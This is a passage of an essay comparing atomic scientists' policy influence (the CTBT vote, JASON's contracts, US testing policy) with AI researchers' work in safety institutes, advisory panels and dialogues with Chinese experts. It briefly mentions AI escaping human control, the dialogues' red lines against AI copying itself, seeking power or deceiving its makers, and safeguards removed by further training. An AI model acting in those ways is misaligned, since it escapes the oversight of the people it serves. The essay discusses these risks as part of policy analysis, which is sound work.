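The negotiators in Geneva failed to reach the unanimity they needed, so supporters took the CTBT to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. Clinton and 65 other leaders signed the treaty on 24 September. US ratification needed two-thirds of the Senate, but on 13 October 1999 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 voted against it.

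Republicans had won control of both houses of Congress in 1994, and 50 of the 54 Republican senators who voted or abstained in 1999 opposed the treaty. Jon Kyl of Arizona had quietly collected promises to vote against it before its supporters knew a vote was coming. The majority leader, Trent Lott, then allowed so little time for hearings and debate that the treaty's supporters could not rouse public opinion. The campaigns against May-Johnson and Sentinel had each depended on a delay of several months that gave scientists time to find allies.

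Kyl's colleagues also had substantive objections, and JASON had dealt with only one of them. They expected the United States to obey the treaty while others cheated with tests too small to detect. They doubted that American restraint would stop any other country from getting the bomb. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some wanted to keep the option of modernising the arsenal. JASON had assumed it would not be modernised. On the stockpile, the laboratories' directors told senators that stewardship had a good chance of working but that they could not guarantee it. The directors had acquiesced in return for funding, but an honest scientist could hardly have promised certainty about the next forty years.

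The National Academy of Sciences later reviewed the technical objections and concluded that a test ban would restrain other countries' weapons far more than very small secret tests could advance them. The review might have reassured a senator who was undecided about the physics, but few of the 51 who voted against the treaty seem to have been. They distrusted other governments and the president who had signed it. Nuclear testing also no longer frightened their voters, so they risked little by voting no.

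Clinton had been able to stop American tests on his own authority, with Congress behind him, but ratifying a treaty required the votes of 67 senators, including many from the other party. The scientists' technical case was enough to support Clinton's decision, but it didn't win nearly enough votes in the Senate. The United States has still followed the treaty's central rule against nuclear test explosions.

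### JASON's quarrels over independence

In 2002 the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which managed JASON's contract, asked the group to admit three members chosen by the agency. JASON refused, and the agency ended the contract. After protests from Congress, a more senior Pentagon office took over the funding, and JASON continued to choose its own members.

The Pentagon gave less explanation for the second break. On 28 March 2019, two days before JASON's contract expired, it announced that it would not award another. It offered instead to pay for a single study, an arrangement that would have stopped other agencies from ordering their own. FAS's *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* quotes an official who did not know the reason, and the responsible office refused to discuss it. Russell Hemley, who led JASON, warned that the group might have to disband after its spring meeting.

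The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories, kept JASON going with a stopgap contract, worth $5 million according to Defense Daily. A spokesman told reporters that the agency needed the group's services without interruption, according to the International Business Times. In a letter of 3 May, members of both parties in both houses of Congress warned that the cancellation could damage national security (Aftergood 2019, *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*). The Pentagon signed a new long-term contract for JASON in February 2021.

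PSAC depended on one president, who could abolish it when he lost patience. JASON has several paying customers, so when one drops it, another that needs its work can step in. Depending on these customers also gives JASON a reason to stay useful to the agencies whose programmes it judges.

The long-term contract was due to expire on 27 August 2026. In its May 2026 notice, the Pentagon sought an organisation to manage JASON next and said it would consider only university-affiliated and federally funded research centres because it needed "unbiased research". The support order of March 2026 runs until the end of February 2027. JASON therefore had money and a sponsor that autumn, but its long-term management had still to be renewed.

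A sponsor can restrain JASON by withholding its findings, without changing its membership. The NNSA plans to spend more than $30 billion on factories for new plutonium pits, the hollow shells inside primaries, and JASON had studied how fast the old pits were ageing. The agency at first withheld the study's unclassified summary and released it only in the summer of 2026, according to Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*. The summary says the pits are starting to age but remain adequate. Opponents took this as proof that the factories were unnecessary, although JASON had also recommended continuing with the plans to make pits, as Fretwell (2026) reports in *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released*.

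### American testing policy since October 2025

In October 2025, President Trump instructed the Department of War, his administration's name for the Pentagon, to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. But the Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads, and Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that Trump might have meant missiles. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon denied that the government had any plans for nuclear explosions.

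Wright went further in the Senate in May 2026, saying the country did not need explosive tests. In testimony quoted by TASS, the Russian state news agency, he said the heads of the laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces had again certified the stockpile using non-explosive experiments. But he added that the president might want a test for "other reasons". Brandon Williams, who runs the NNSA, told senators before his appointment that he would not recommend a test, and has since said the decision is Trump's.

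The administration now complains that other countries are cheating. At an event in October 2026, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, repeated the charges that China had set off a nuclear explosion in June 2020 and that Russia had also tested in secret. Both countries deny the charges. The US government's invitation to the event called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The concern about verification has some basis, because the monitoring network could miss a very small explosion.

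The United States would not necessarily gain by testing too. American officials put the alleged Chinese explosion at 10 tons. JASON found in 1995 that even a 100-ton test could mislead designers about how an American warhead would perform, so they would learn little about the stockpile from a test the size of China's. They would learn more from larger tests, but other countries would probably follow, and those with fewer past tests would have more to learn. The experts Losey interviewed in *Experts* (2025) expected rivals to use the chance to catch up.

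American officials have also looked for ways to check the suspicion. In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France proposed talks with China and Russia on detecting tests of any size. American and Chinese officials have quietly discussed the 2020 event, although Chinese officials denied a press report that they had offered visits to Chinese laboratories. On 30 September the NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. Seven weeks later, in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps for managing those risks or limiting arsenals.

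## How far AI resembles the nuclear case

In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of them had helped build the technology they were warning about, so the atomic scientists were an obvious comparison. But Bethe, Garwin and Drell influenced governments under particular conditions, and AI researchers can expect similar influence only if those conditions still hold.

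### Hatz's review of the literature

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the political scientist Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some cover the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission to the failure of the Baruch Plan. Others deal with military strategy or international institutions. Those on institutions often take as their model the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A newer group looks at domestic safety rules, such as those for nuclear power stations.

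Some writers study one episode or treaty closely, some compare several industries, and others use the nuclear precedent loosely to frame a strategic argument or support a proposal. Most admit that AI and nuclear technology differ in important ways. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. If Bohr could propose international control to Churchill and Roosevelt, for example, a similar plan for AI is at least worth considering.

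Her selection of works probably favoured this conclusion. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and works that made no recommendations for AI, so most of the remaining writers had found something in nuclear history they could use.

Scientists' influence is a small part of this literature. Hatz cites Katja Grace's 2015 study of Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret, which found that he had limited or ambiguous success. She also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its main ideas. Rivals would stay close behind, so developers who put off safety work until the end would have little time for it. Ord and others also warn that there was only one nuclear age, so nobody can see what would have happened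 without the scientists.

### The case for the comparison

In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought more than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear policy to a meeting in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, helped pay for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the federation's summary of the discussion, calls the analogy "informative and incomplete". Participants pointed out that both technologies could cause a catastrophe, have civilian and military uses, and might start arms races.

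They also wrote that policymakers often don't understand AI models well enough to write precise rules for them, while AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave in a crisis. Scientists might fill this gap. Congress had a similar problem in the autumn of 1945, and it listened to unknown young physicists because they could explain the bomb.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), both of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, make a stronger case, limited to military AI, in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They say that arms control has made rival powers safer and that it depends on each side being able to check what the other is doing. No one can yet check whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that cause a catastrophic escalation. Developing methods for checking this will require AI researchers,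 so Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control research.

The nuclear precedent was chosen because its stakes are comparable to those of AI, because it offers the longest record of hostile powers reaching verifiable agreements, and because AI researchers already know its basic ideas. That familiarity makes nuclear history a convenient way to explain the problem, but it isn't evidence that the two cases are alike.

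Fujimoto and Benz make a stronger case that governments need AI researchers than that governments will listen to them. American and Soviet leaders left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty because the problem of verifying a ban on them was unsolved. Fujimoto and Benz cite Pugwash as a famous example of scientists helping to reduce the nuclear danger, but the evidence that it changed Soviet policy on missile defence is mixed.

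Others are already copying the Pugwash model. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes a conference in California in April 2026, where more than 100 people from governments, universities and AI companies discussed nuclear and biological risks. The organisers plan a second one for April 2027.

### The case against it

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want to build AI faster can thus cite the same history as people who want to control it.

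Gibbons still finds one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. But a nuclear launch kills people directly, while most of the harm from a model would come later, when other people misused it.

In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) says that people who compare AI with the nuclear arms race know that the world survived the Cold War, and he thinks this leads them to underestimate both the danger and how new it is. He also thinks the economics are completely different. AI depends on private fortunes and borrowed money, he writes, and its makers are not "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls". He repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

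Tooze's first objection applies to people who remember only that the story ended well. The scientists' own record offers little comfort, because it includes many defeats. His economic objection is much stronger. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion, apparently in today's money, and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion. Any official who takes a researcher's advice to slow down has to consider the effect on investors and pensions, which Truman did not have to do when his advisers asked him not to build the hydrogen bomb.

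Another common objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives this as a reason for calling policy based on the analogy "conceptually flawed". In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out that a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. By contrast, they see a sharp line between civil and military nuclear technology, and say that reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose. That exaggerates the difference, since France commercially reprocesses fuel from its power stations, and the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had trouble drawing the same line in 1946.

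The objection does matter for public campaigns. Parents who opposed atmospheric tests in the 1950s gave up nothing they used, but many of the people AI researchers would ask to support restraint already use AI every day.

### Private companies instead of a state project

The American government commissioned and owned the first atomic bombs, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

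This makes advising a president less effective. Once Eisenhower's advisers had told him that a pause in testing was safe, he could order his own agencies to stop. A president who accepted similar advice about AI would have to persuade the companies or find legal authority to compel them. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast discussion, the nuclear policy scholars LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The atomic scientists' experience partly supports putting domestic governance first, since they won civilian control in Congress in 1946 but failed to get international control. However, they did not face an industry with its own lobbyists.

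Private ownership also gives researchers some advantages. The AEC ended Oppenheimer's advisory career by withdrawing his clearance, and people who revealed atomic secrets risked prison or execution. An AI company can dismiss a researcher or enforce a confidentiality agreement, but the researcher can often find work at a rival or a university. Researchers can also press their employers, who decide when to release a model. The scientists at Los Alamos had no comparable influence over when the Army used the bomb.

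Private firms took part in the nuclear programme too. DuPont built and ran the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford. But the firms worked to government orders and could not sell what they made to anyone else.

### Researchers' financial interests

AI companies often pay their researchers partly in shares, so a rule that slows a company down can cost its own experts money. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) considers AI's expert communities closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists in government programmes were, and warns that the sums involved may distort debates about safety. Even so, he credits experts who criticised voluntary guidelines with contributing to the Biden administration's binding safety rules of October 2023.

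The atomic scientists also had a personal stake in the policies they advised on, since a physicist's reputation, career and research programme could all depend on a weapon going ahead. Lawrence and Teller asked Eisenhower for years of further tests to develop "clean" bombs, and the tests would also have kept their laboratories busy. In the 1990s the weapons laboratories gave up testing in return for a guaranteed budget.

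The physicists had no ownership stake in nuclear weapons. That made it easier for the government to buy their cooperation, because it could offer a laboratory other work worth as much as nuclear testing. Compensating the shareholders of an AI company whose value depends on selling ever more capable models would be far more expensive.

Researchers who own shares in an AI company are more credible when they call for a rule that would reduce the value of those shares, because they have something to lose. Neither Bethe nor Garwin stood to lose a fortune over missile defence. Researchers don't gain this credibility when the rule would mainly burden their company's smaller competitors, and officials can't tell the two cases apart unless researchers disclose what they own.

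### No single event like Hiroshima

The bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone what the scientists had been unable to discuss in public. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that policymakers will regulate AI without a similar catastrophe. In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, Ankit Panda suggests that AI might never have a "Hiroshima moment" and might instead spread gradually, like electricity. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, similarly compares the danger to nuclear winter rather than to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack.

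Without such an event, AI researchers will find it harder to get attention as quickly as the scientists' lobby did in 1945.

AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, but that difference is easy to exaggerate. Hiroshima did not lead to international control of nuclear weapons. The campaign against atmospheric testing did succeed, and it was about fallout, whose harm was slow and invisible. Commoner's group showed that children were absorbing fallout by measuring strontium in their teeth. The contamination of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat, also helped the campaign, but most of the people who worried about fallout had never been near an explosion. AI researchers could do something similar if they measured a harm that people already cared about, and if outsiders could collect the evidence without a company's permission.

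Even the arrival of nuclear weapons was less obvious than it now seems. Panda notes that analysts disagreed about whether the debris American aircraft collected after the first Soviet test in 1949 came from a bomb, and that Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviet Union had one. People might take even longer to agree that a company had made an AI breakthrough, because its software would leave no debris in the air.

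### Software that copies easily

A country that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can weigh both. Software costs almost nothing to copy. Once a company has openly released a model, governments can do little to stop people using it. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

Timing matters more for scientists advising on AI than it did for those advising on nuclear testing. The United States could stop testing in 1958, after more than a decade of explosions, and still gain something. A company gains much less by withdrawing a dangerous model that is already on thousands of computers. Scientists would have to give their advice before release, when there is less evidence of harm and the company has most reason to hope for the best. Bohr had the same difficulty in 1944, when he asked leaders to act on a weapon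 that did not yet exist.

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium that inspectors could count. Few companies can make them, and developers need large numbers of them to train the most capable models. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker that found verification might be manageable if treaties focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. But chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to find. Panda also points out that the IAEA can define a significant quantity of plutonium largely from physics, while the danger of an AI system depends on its data, design and training as well as its computing power.

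The contrast between software and uranium matters less for the atomic scientists' own campaigns. Governments checked for explosions under the test bans, and for radars and interceptors under the ABM Treaty. Neither required anyone to count uranium or plutonium. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn AI specialists against confusing two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks civilian programmes inside a country, whereas arms control verification lets the parties to an agreement check one another. AI may need both, and success at one would not guarantee success at the other.

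### No agreed unit of measurement

Nuclear negotiators could argue about numbers. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the quota of yearly inspections summed up the American and Soviet disagreement over a complete test ban. Scientists were useful in such talks because they could say what a cheat could hide under each figure.

Fujimoto and Benz give a later example from a 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles. The treaty prohibited only one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI researchers have no test of dangerous behaviour that experts on all sides would accept in the same way. Participants in the Washington meeting described models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, so a single score would be misleading.

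One candidate for a treaty limit is the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. Fujimoto and Benz propose studying whether it tracks risk closely enough in military systems to serve that purpose. A fixed limit on computation would allow more capable models as training methods improved, whereas an explosion of 150 kilotons is as powerful now as it was in 1974. If, hypothetically, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability each year, then after three years a developer could stay within the limit and build a model that would once have needed eight times as much computation.

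The lack of a unit of measurement makes it harder for AI researchers to give officials a clear answer, but researchers who devised a convincing test might have influence similar to that of the experts who met at Geneva in 1958. Those experts shaped five years of negotiations by deciding what a monitoring network could detect.

Even in the nuclear case, American estimates of Soviet earthquakes and nuclear test yields were wrong for years, and better data did not end the quarrel over inspections. Panda and McKeon conclude that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and they expect the same for AI.

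### Knowledge that dates in months

Bethe was still a leading authority on nuclear weapons more than twenty years after the war, but an AI researcher who leaves a company may know little about its newest models a year later. Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's warning that AI may change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating, whereas nuclear weapons developed over decades.

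Independent advisers are at a serious disadvantage in AI. Many of the most effective atomic scientists were professors who spent part of the year on secret work and could risk annoying the government. In AI, the people with the most current knowledge usually still work for the companies, and they have the most to lose by speaking out. Slow, careful studies are also less useful in AI. The American Physical Society released its report on laser weapons almost three and a half years after authorising it, and a delay that long would make many technical findings about AI obsolete.

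Some nuclear advice went out of date as fast as advice about AI does. The technical objections to the hydrogen bomb and the Geneva experts' estimates both became untenable within months, which damaged the advisers' credibility. AI researchers run that risk more often, so they would do better to base their case on points that a new model is unlikely to overturn, such as whether outsiders can inspect a company's safety tests.

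### Experts who disagree about the danger

Some leading researchers fear that AI could escape human control and end human life, while others see little evidence for this. McNamara contrasts Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks, with experts who worry more about failures in ordinary infrastructure. Shaw and colleagues describe a similar divide in 2026 between people who worry about extinction and people who worry that terrorists might use AI to make weapons.

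Like AI researchers, atomic scientists were divided, and officials from Strauss to Nixon's staff took advantage of it. But scientists can influence policy without all agreeing, as PSAC did when it persuaded Eisenhower while Teller was still arguing the opposite.

Atomic scientists mostly agreed on what nuclear weapons would do, even when, like Bethe and Teller, they disagreed about policy. AI researchers disagree about whether the worst danger exists. An official who wants to reject a warning about extinction can find a respected scientist who thinks the scenario is unrealistic. After the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952, no official could find a respected scientist who thought such a bomb was unrealistic.

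The dispute over fallout is a closer parallel, since Pauling and Teller disagreed about how serious the harm was. Kennedy and Khrushchev were able to ban atmospheric tests without deciding who was right about the number of deaths, because both countries could still test underground. AI researchers who disagree about the risk of extinction could likewise support the same limited measure for different reasons, if it restricted governments and companies as little as the test ban restricted the weapons laboratories.

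## AI researchers in government and advisory work

Since 2023, AI researchers have tried nearly every method the atomic scientists used to influence policy. Some have joined governments or advisory panels, some have met privately with Chinese colleagues, and others have campaigned for laws or publicly criticised their employers. Most of these efforts are too recent to judge by their results, since six years passed between Pauling's petition and the treaty that ended most atmospheric testing. But it is already clear how much access the researchers got and who could take it away.

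### The British institute

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to run a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million. That November, when Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. It hired people who had worked at leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its chief scientist. Jade Leung, also from OpenAI, became its chief technology officer and later advised the prime minister on AI.

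The institute's staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into computers. Companies gave them early access voluntarily. The staff could warn ministers and the developer about a model, but they had no power to stop its release.

The closest nuclear precedent is Bethe's 1958 working group, which used secret data to tell Eisenhower what the United States would lose by halting nuclear tests. The group had no power to stop anything either, but the government owned the data, and the president could order the Atomic Energy Commission to share it. A British prime minister can only ask an American company to share a model, and the company could refuse after a test that embarrassed it.

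Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election, and in February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's remit but did not change the researchers' main work. On the same day, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests, to explore using the company's AI in public services. The AEC had a similar conflict of interest in the 1950s, when it made nuclear bombs and also assured the public that fallout was harmless.

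### The American centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Paul Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. At OpenAI, he had helped develop the now standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He then founded a research group whose testing team became METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

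In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the U.S. AI Safety Institute examine their major models before and after release. That autumn, American and British testers jointly examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude before its release.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. The centre still tested models and published critical evaluations of those from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

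In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, but he lasted only four days. According to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, The Hill reported that the White House pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. MeriTalk cites a similar account in the Washington Post, in which the White House had only just realised that Burns used to work there. In Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had changed its mind.

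His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

Truman let Oppenheimer's term on the General Advisory Committee run out in 1952 after hearing complaints about his opinions. If the press accounts are right, the White House removed Burns because of his former employer, before he had given any advice. Most people who understand the newest models have worked for one of a few companies, so an administration that quarrels with one of them and refuses its former staff will have far fewer experts to choose from.

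### The end of publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI. According to later reports, officials had told it to stop publishing its findings.

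Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials. In Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he agreed that the NSA's expertise was essential, but asked them to let the centre keep working and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He pointed out that the centre's public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. The centre had still published nothing more by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

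There is a good case for keeping some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model hacks a bank would help criminals. But secrecy can preserve mistakes, as it did with the Air Force's inflated count of Soviet earthquakes. A mistake in a classified AI test could go unnoticed for years, until after the model was obsolete.

In the autumn the centre got a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the president's preferred term for AI. In October the White House planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report in The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with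 the Commerce Department.

Critics fear that White House officials will alter or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh, who works on AI at the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others expect the move to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre needs the money, since its $10 million annual budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

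PSAC's history supports both views. Direct access to Eisenhower gave its scientists influence but left them with no other protector when Nixon turned against them. They could return to their professorships, but the centre's staff are government employees who could lose their salaries for contradicting the White House.

The centre's staff are also further from the president than PSAC was. In October, Trump put four officials in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, including the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. None had been an AI researcher. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

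### Rules on shareholdings

American law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that would directly affect their own investments, or those of a spouse or young child. Employees who own such investments can sell them, stay out of the matter or ask for a waiver. An exemption for small holdings covers only publicly traded securities, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had when Burns was appointed. A researcher who joined the centre from either company with shares would therefore usually have had to sell them to do the job. Employees who have to sell can defer the capital gains tax.

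Britain dealt with Hogarth's investments individually. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built large general-purpose models or safety tools for them.

These rules reduce the worry that government experts will protect their own fortunes, but they make public service expensive. A researcher who sells shares in a fast-growing company gives up all later gains.

Officials can also waive conflict-of-interest rules. The White House gave David Sacks, the investor who led its AI policy until March 2026, waivers that let him work on AI while keeping some related investments. Burns's case suggests that selling shares may not resolve concerns about a researcher's industry ties, since the reported objection was to where he had worked.

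### Three advisory panels

Governments have also asked for advice from outside experts, and have chosen them in very different ways.

| Panel | Who chooses the members | Who sets the subject |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair, who leads a team of independent writers; about 30 governments and several international bodies nominate advisers | Governments, beginning with those at the Bletchley summit |
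| UN scientific panel on AI | The secretary-general proposes 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them | The General Assembly |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) | The president | The president |

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, chairs the International AI Safety Report. He and about 100 other experts published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. They summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how developers could reduce that harm, but they don't recommend policies. Governments can comment on drafts, and the writers decide the final text.

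The 1958 Conference of Experts in Geneva is the closest precedent for Bengio's group, since the experts there also tried to agree on facts across borders. But they had a single question to answer, and three governments were ready to negotiate once they had answered it. Bengio's group covers risks ranging from fraud to loss of human control, and no treaty negotiation depends on its conclusions, so its influence is hard to trace. The United States also declined to endorse the second edition of its report, although the writers did not need US approval to publish.

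The General Assembly created the UN panel by resolution in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from one country. They are required to write an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026, so the country with the leading AI companies has little political commitment to the panel's findings.

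In 1955, during the alarm over fallout, the General Assembly created a similar body, a scientific committee on atomic radiation to which 15 governments sent experts. That committee could work from measurements of strontium in soil, milk and bone, which scientists in any country could repeat. The AI panel's members depend much more on companies for their evidence, and their subject is far wider.

PCAST is formally the closest successor to PSAC, but its membership is almost the reverse of PSAC's. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) names 13 members and two co-chairs, Sacks and Kratsios. Eight of the 13 lead, founded or finance companies that sell AI or the computers it runs on, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The American Institute of Physics found only one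 university scientist among the 13, the physicist John Martinis, and called this a striking departure from earlier councils. The council can have up to 24 members, so the president could still change the balance by appointing more.

Trump has asked the council for a report on the risks of AI. Its members know more about the industry's plans than most professors do, and several could carry out their own recommendations without waiting for a law. But they would also be judging the products that made them rich. Eisenhower trusted PSAC on the test ban partly because its members did not depend on the weapons laboratories. If Trump's council concludes that the risks are manageable, it will reassure few of the people who now doubt that.

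Unlike JASON, none of these panels chooses its own members. A president who dislikes PCAST's advice can replace its members, and governments can decline to commission another edition of Bengio's report.

### Talks with Chinese scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the most deliberate imitation of Pugwash. Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, started them with the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Western and Chinese researchers met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, also took part.

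In Beijing the participants recalled that scientific and governmental coordination had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. They proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, act to unduly increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its makers. In Venice they called on governments to prepare together for emergencies and fund research on verification.

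At the early Pugwash meetings, American physicists had to persuade Soviet colleagues who disagreed with them about missile defence. Most participants in the AI dialogues were already worried about catastrophic risks. A joint statement from them is useful evidence that Chinese and Western experts can share a concern, but officials can learn little from it about whether sceptics in either country would change their minds.

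The dialogues also have to reach more people than Pugwash did, because a president who agrees with the scientists must still restrain several competing companies.

Official diplomacy faintly reflects the scientists' concerns. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, although Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

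This language is close to the dialogues' statements, but that is weak evidence of influence. The American government had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in control of nuclear launches, and neither leader had much reason to oppose the principle of human control. An agreement that included the more specific red lines, such as the one against unapproved self-improvement, would be better evidence. Those red lines do not appear in either leader's public description of the Shenzhen talks.

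The California conference of April 2026 included AI companies. Its organisers, Shaw and colleagues, afterwards released seven principles, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons. They say several leading AI companies and some states have endorsed the need for further meetings, but admit that many of the firms and investors they most need to reach do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

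Those organisers want to influence decisions before formal diplomacy catches up, and they have reason to. At the 2026 conference to review the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every reference to AI from the draft and still could not agree on a final document.

### Two California bills

AI researchers have had their clearest effect on legislation in California, where many of the leading companies are based. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computation. The bill would have required developers of these models to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

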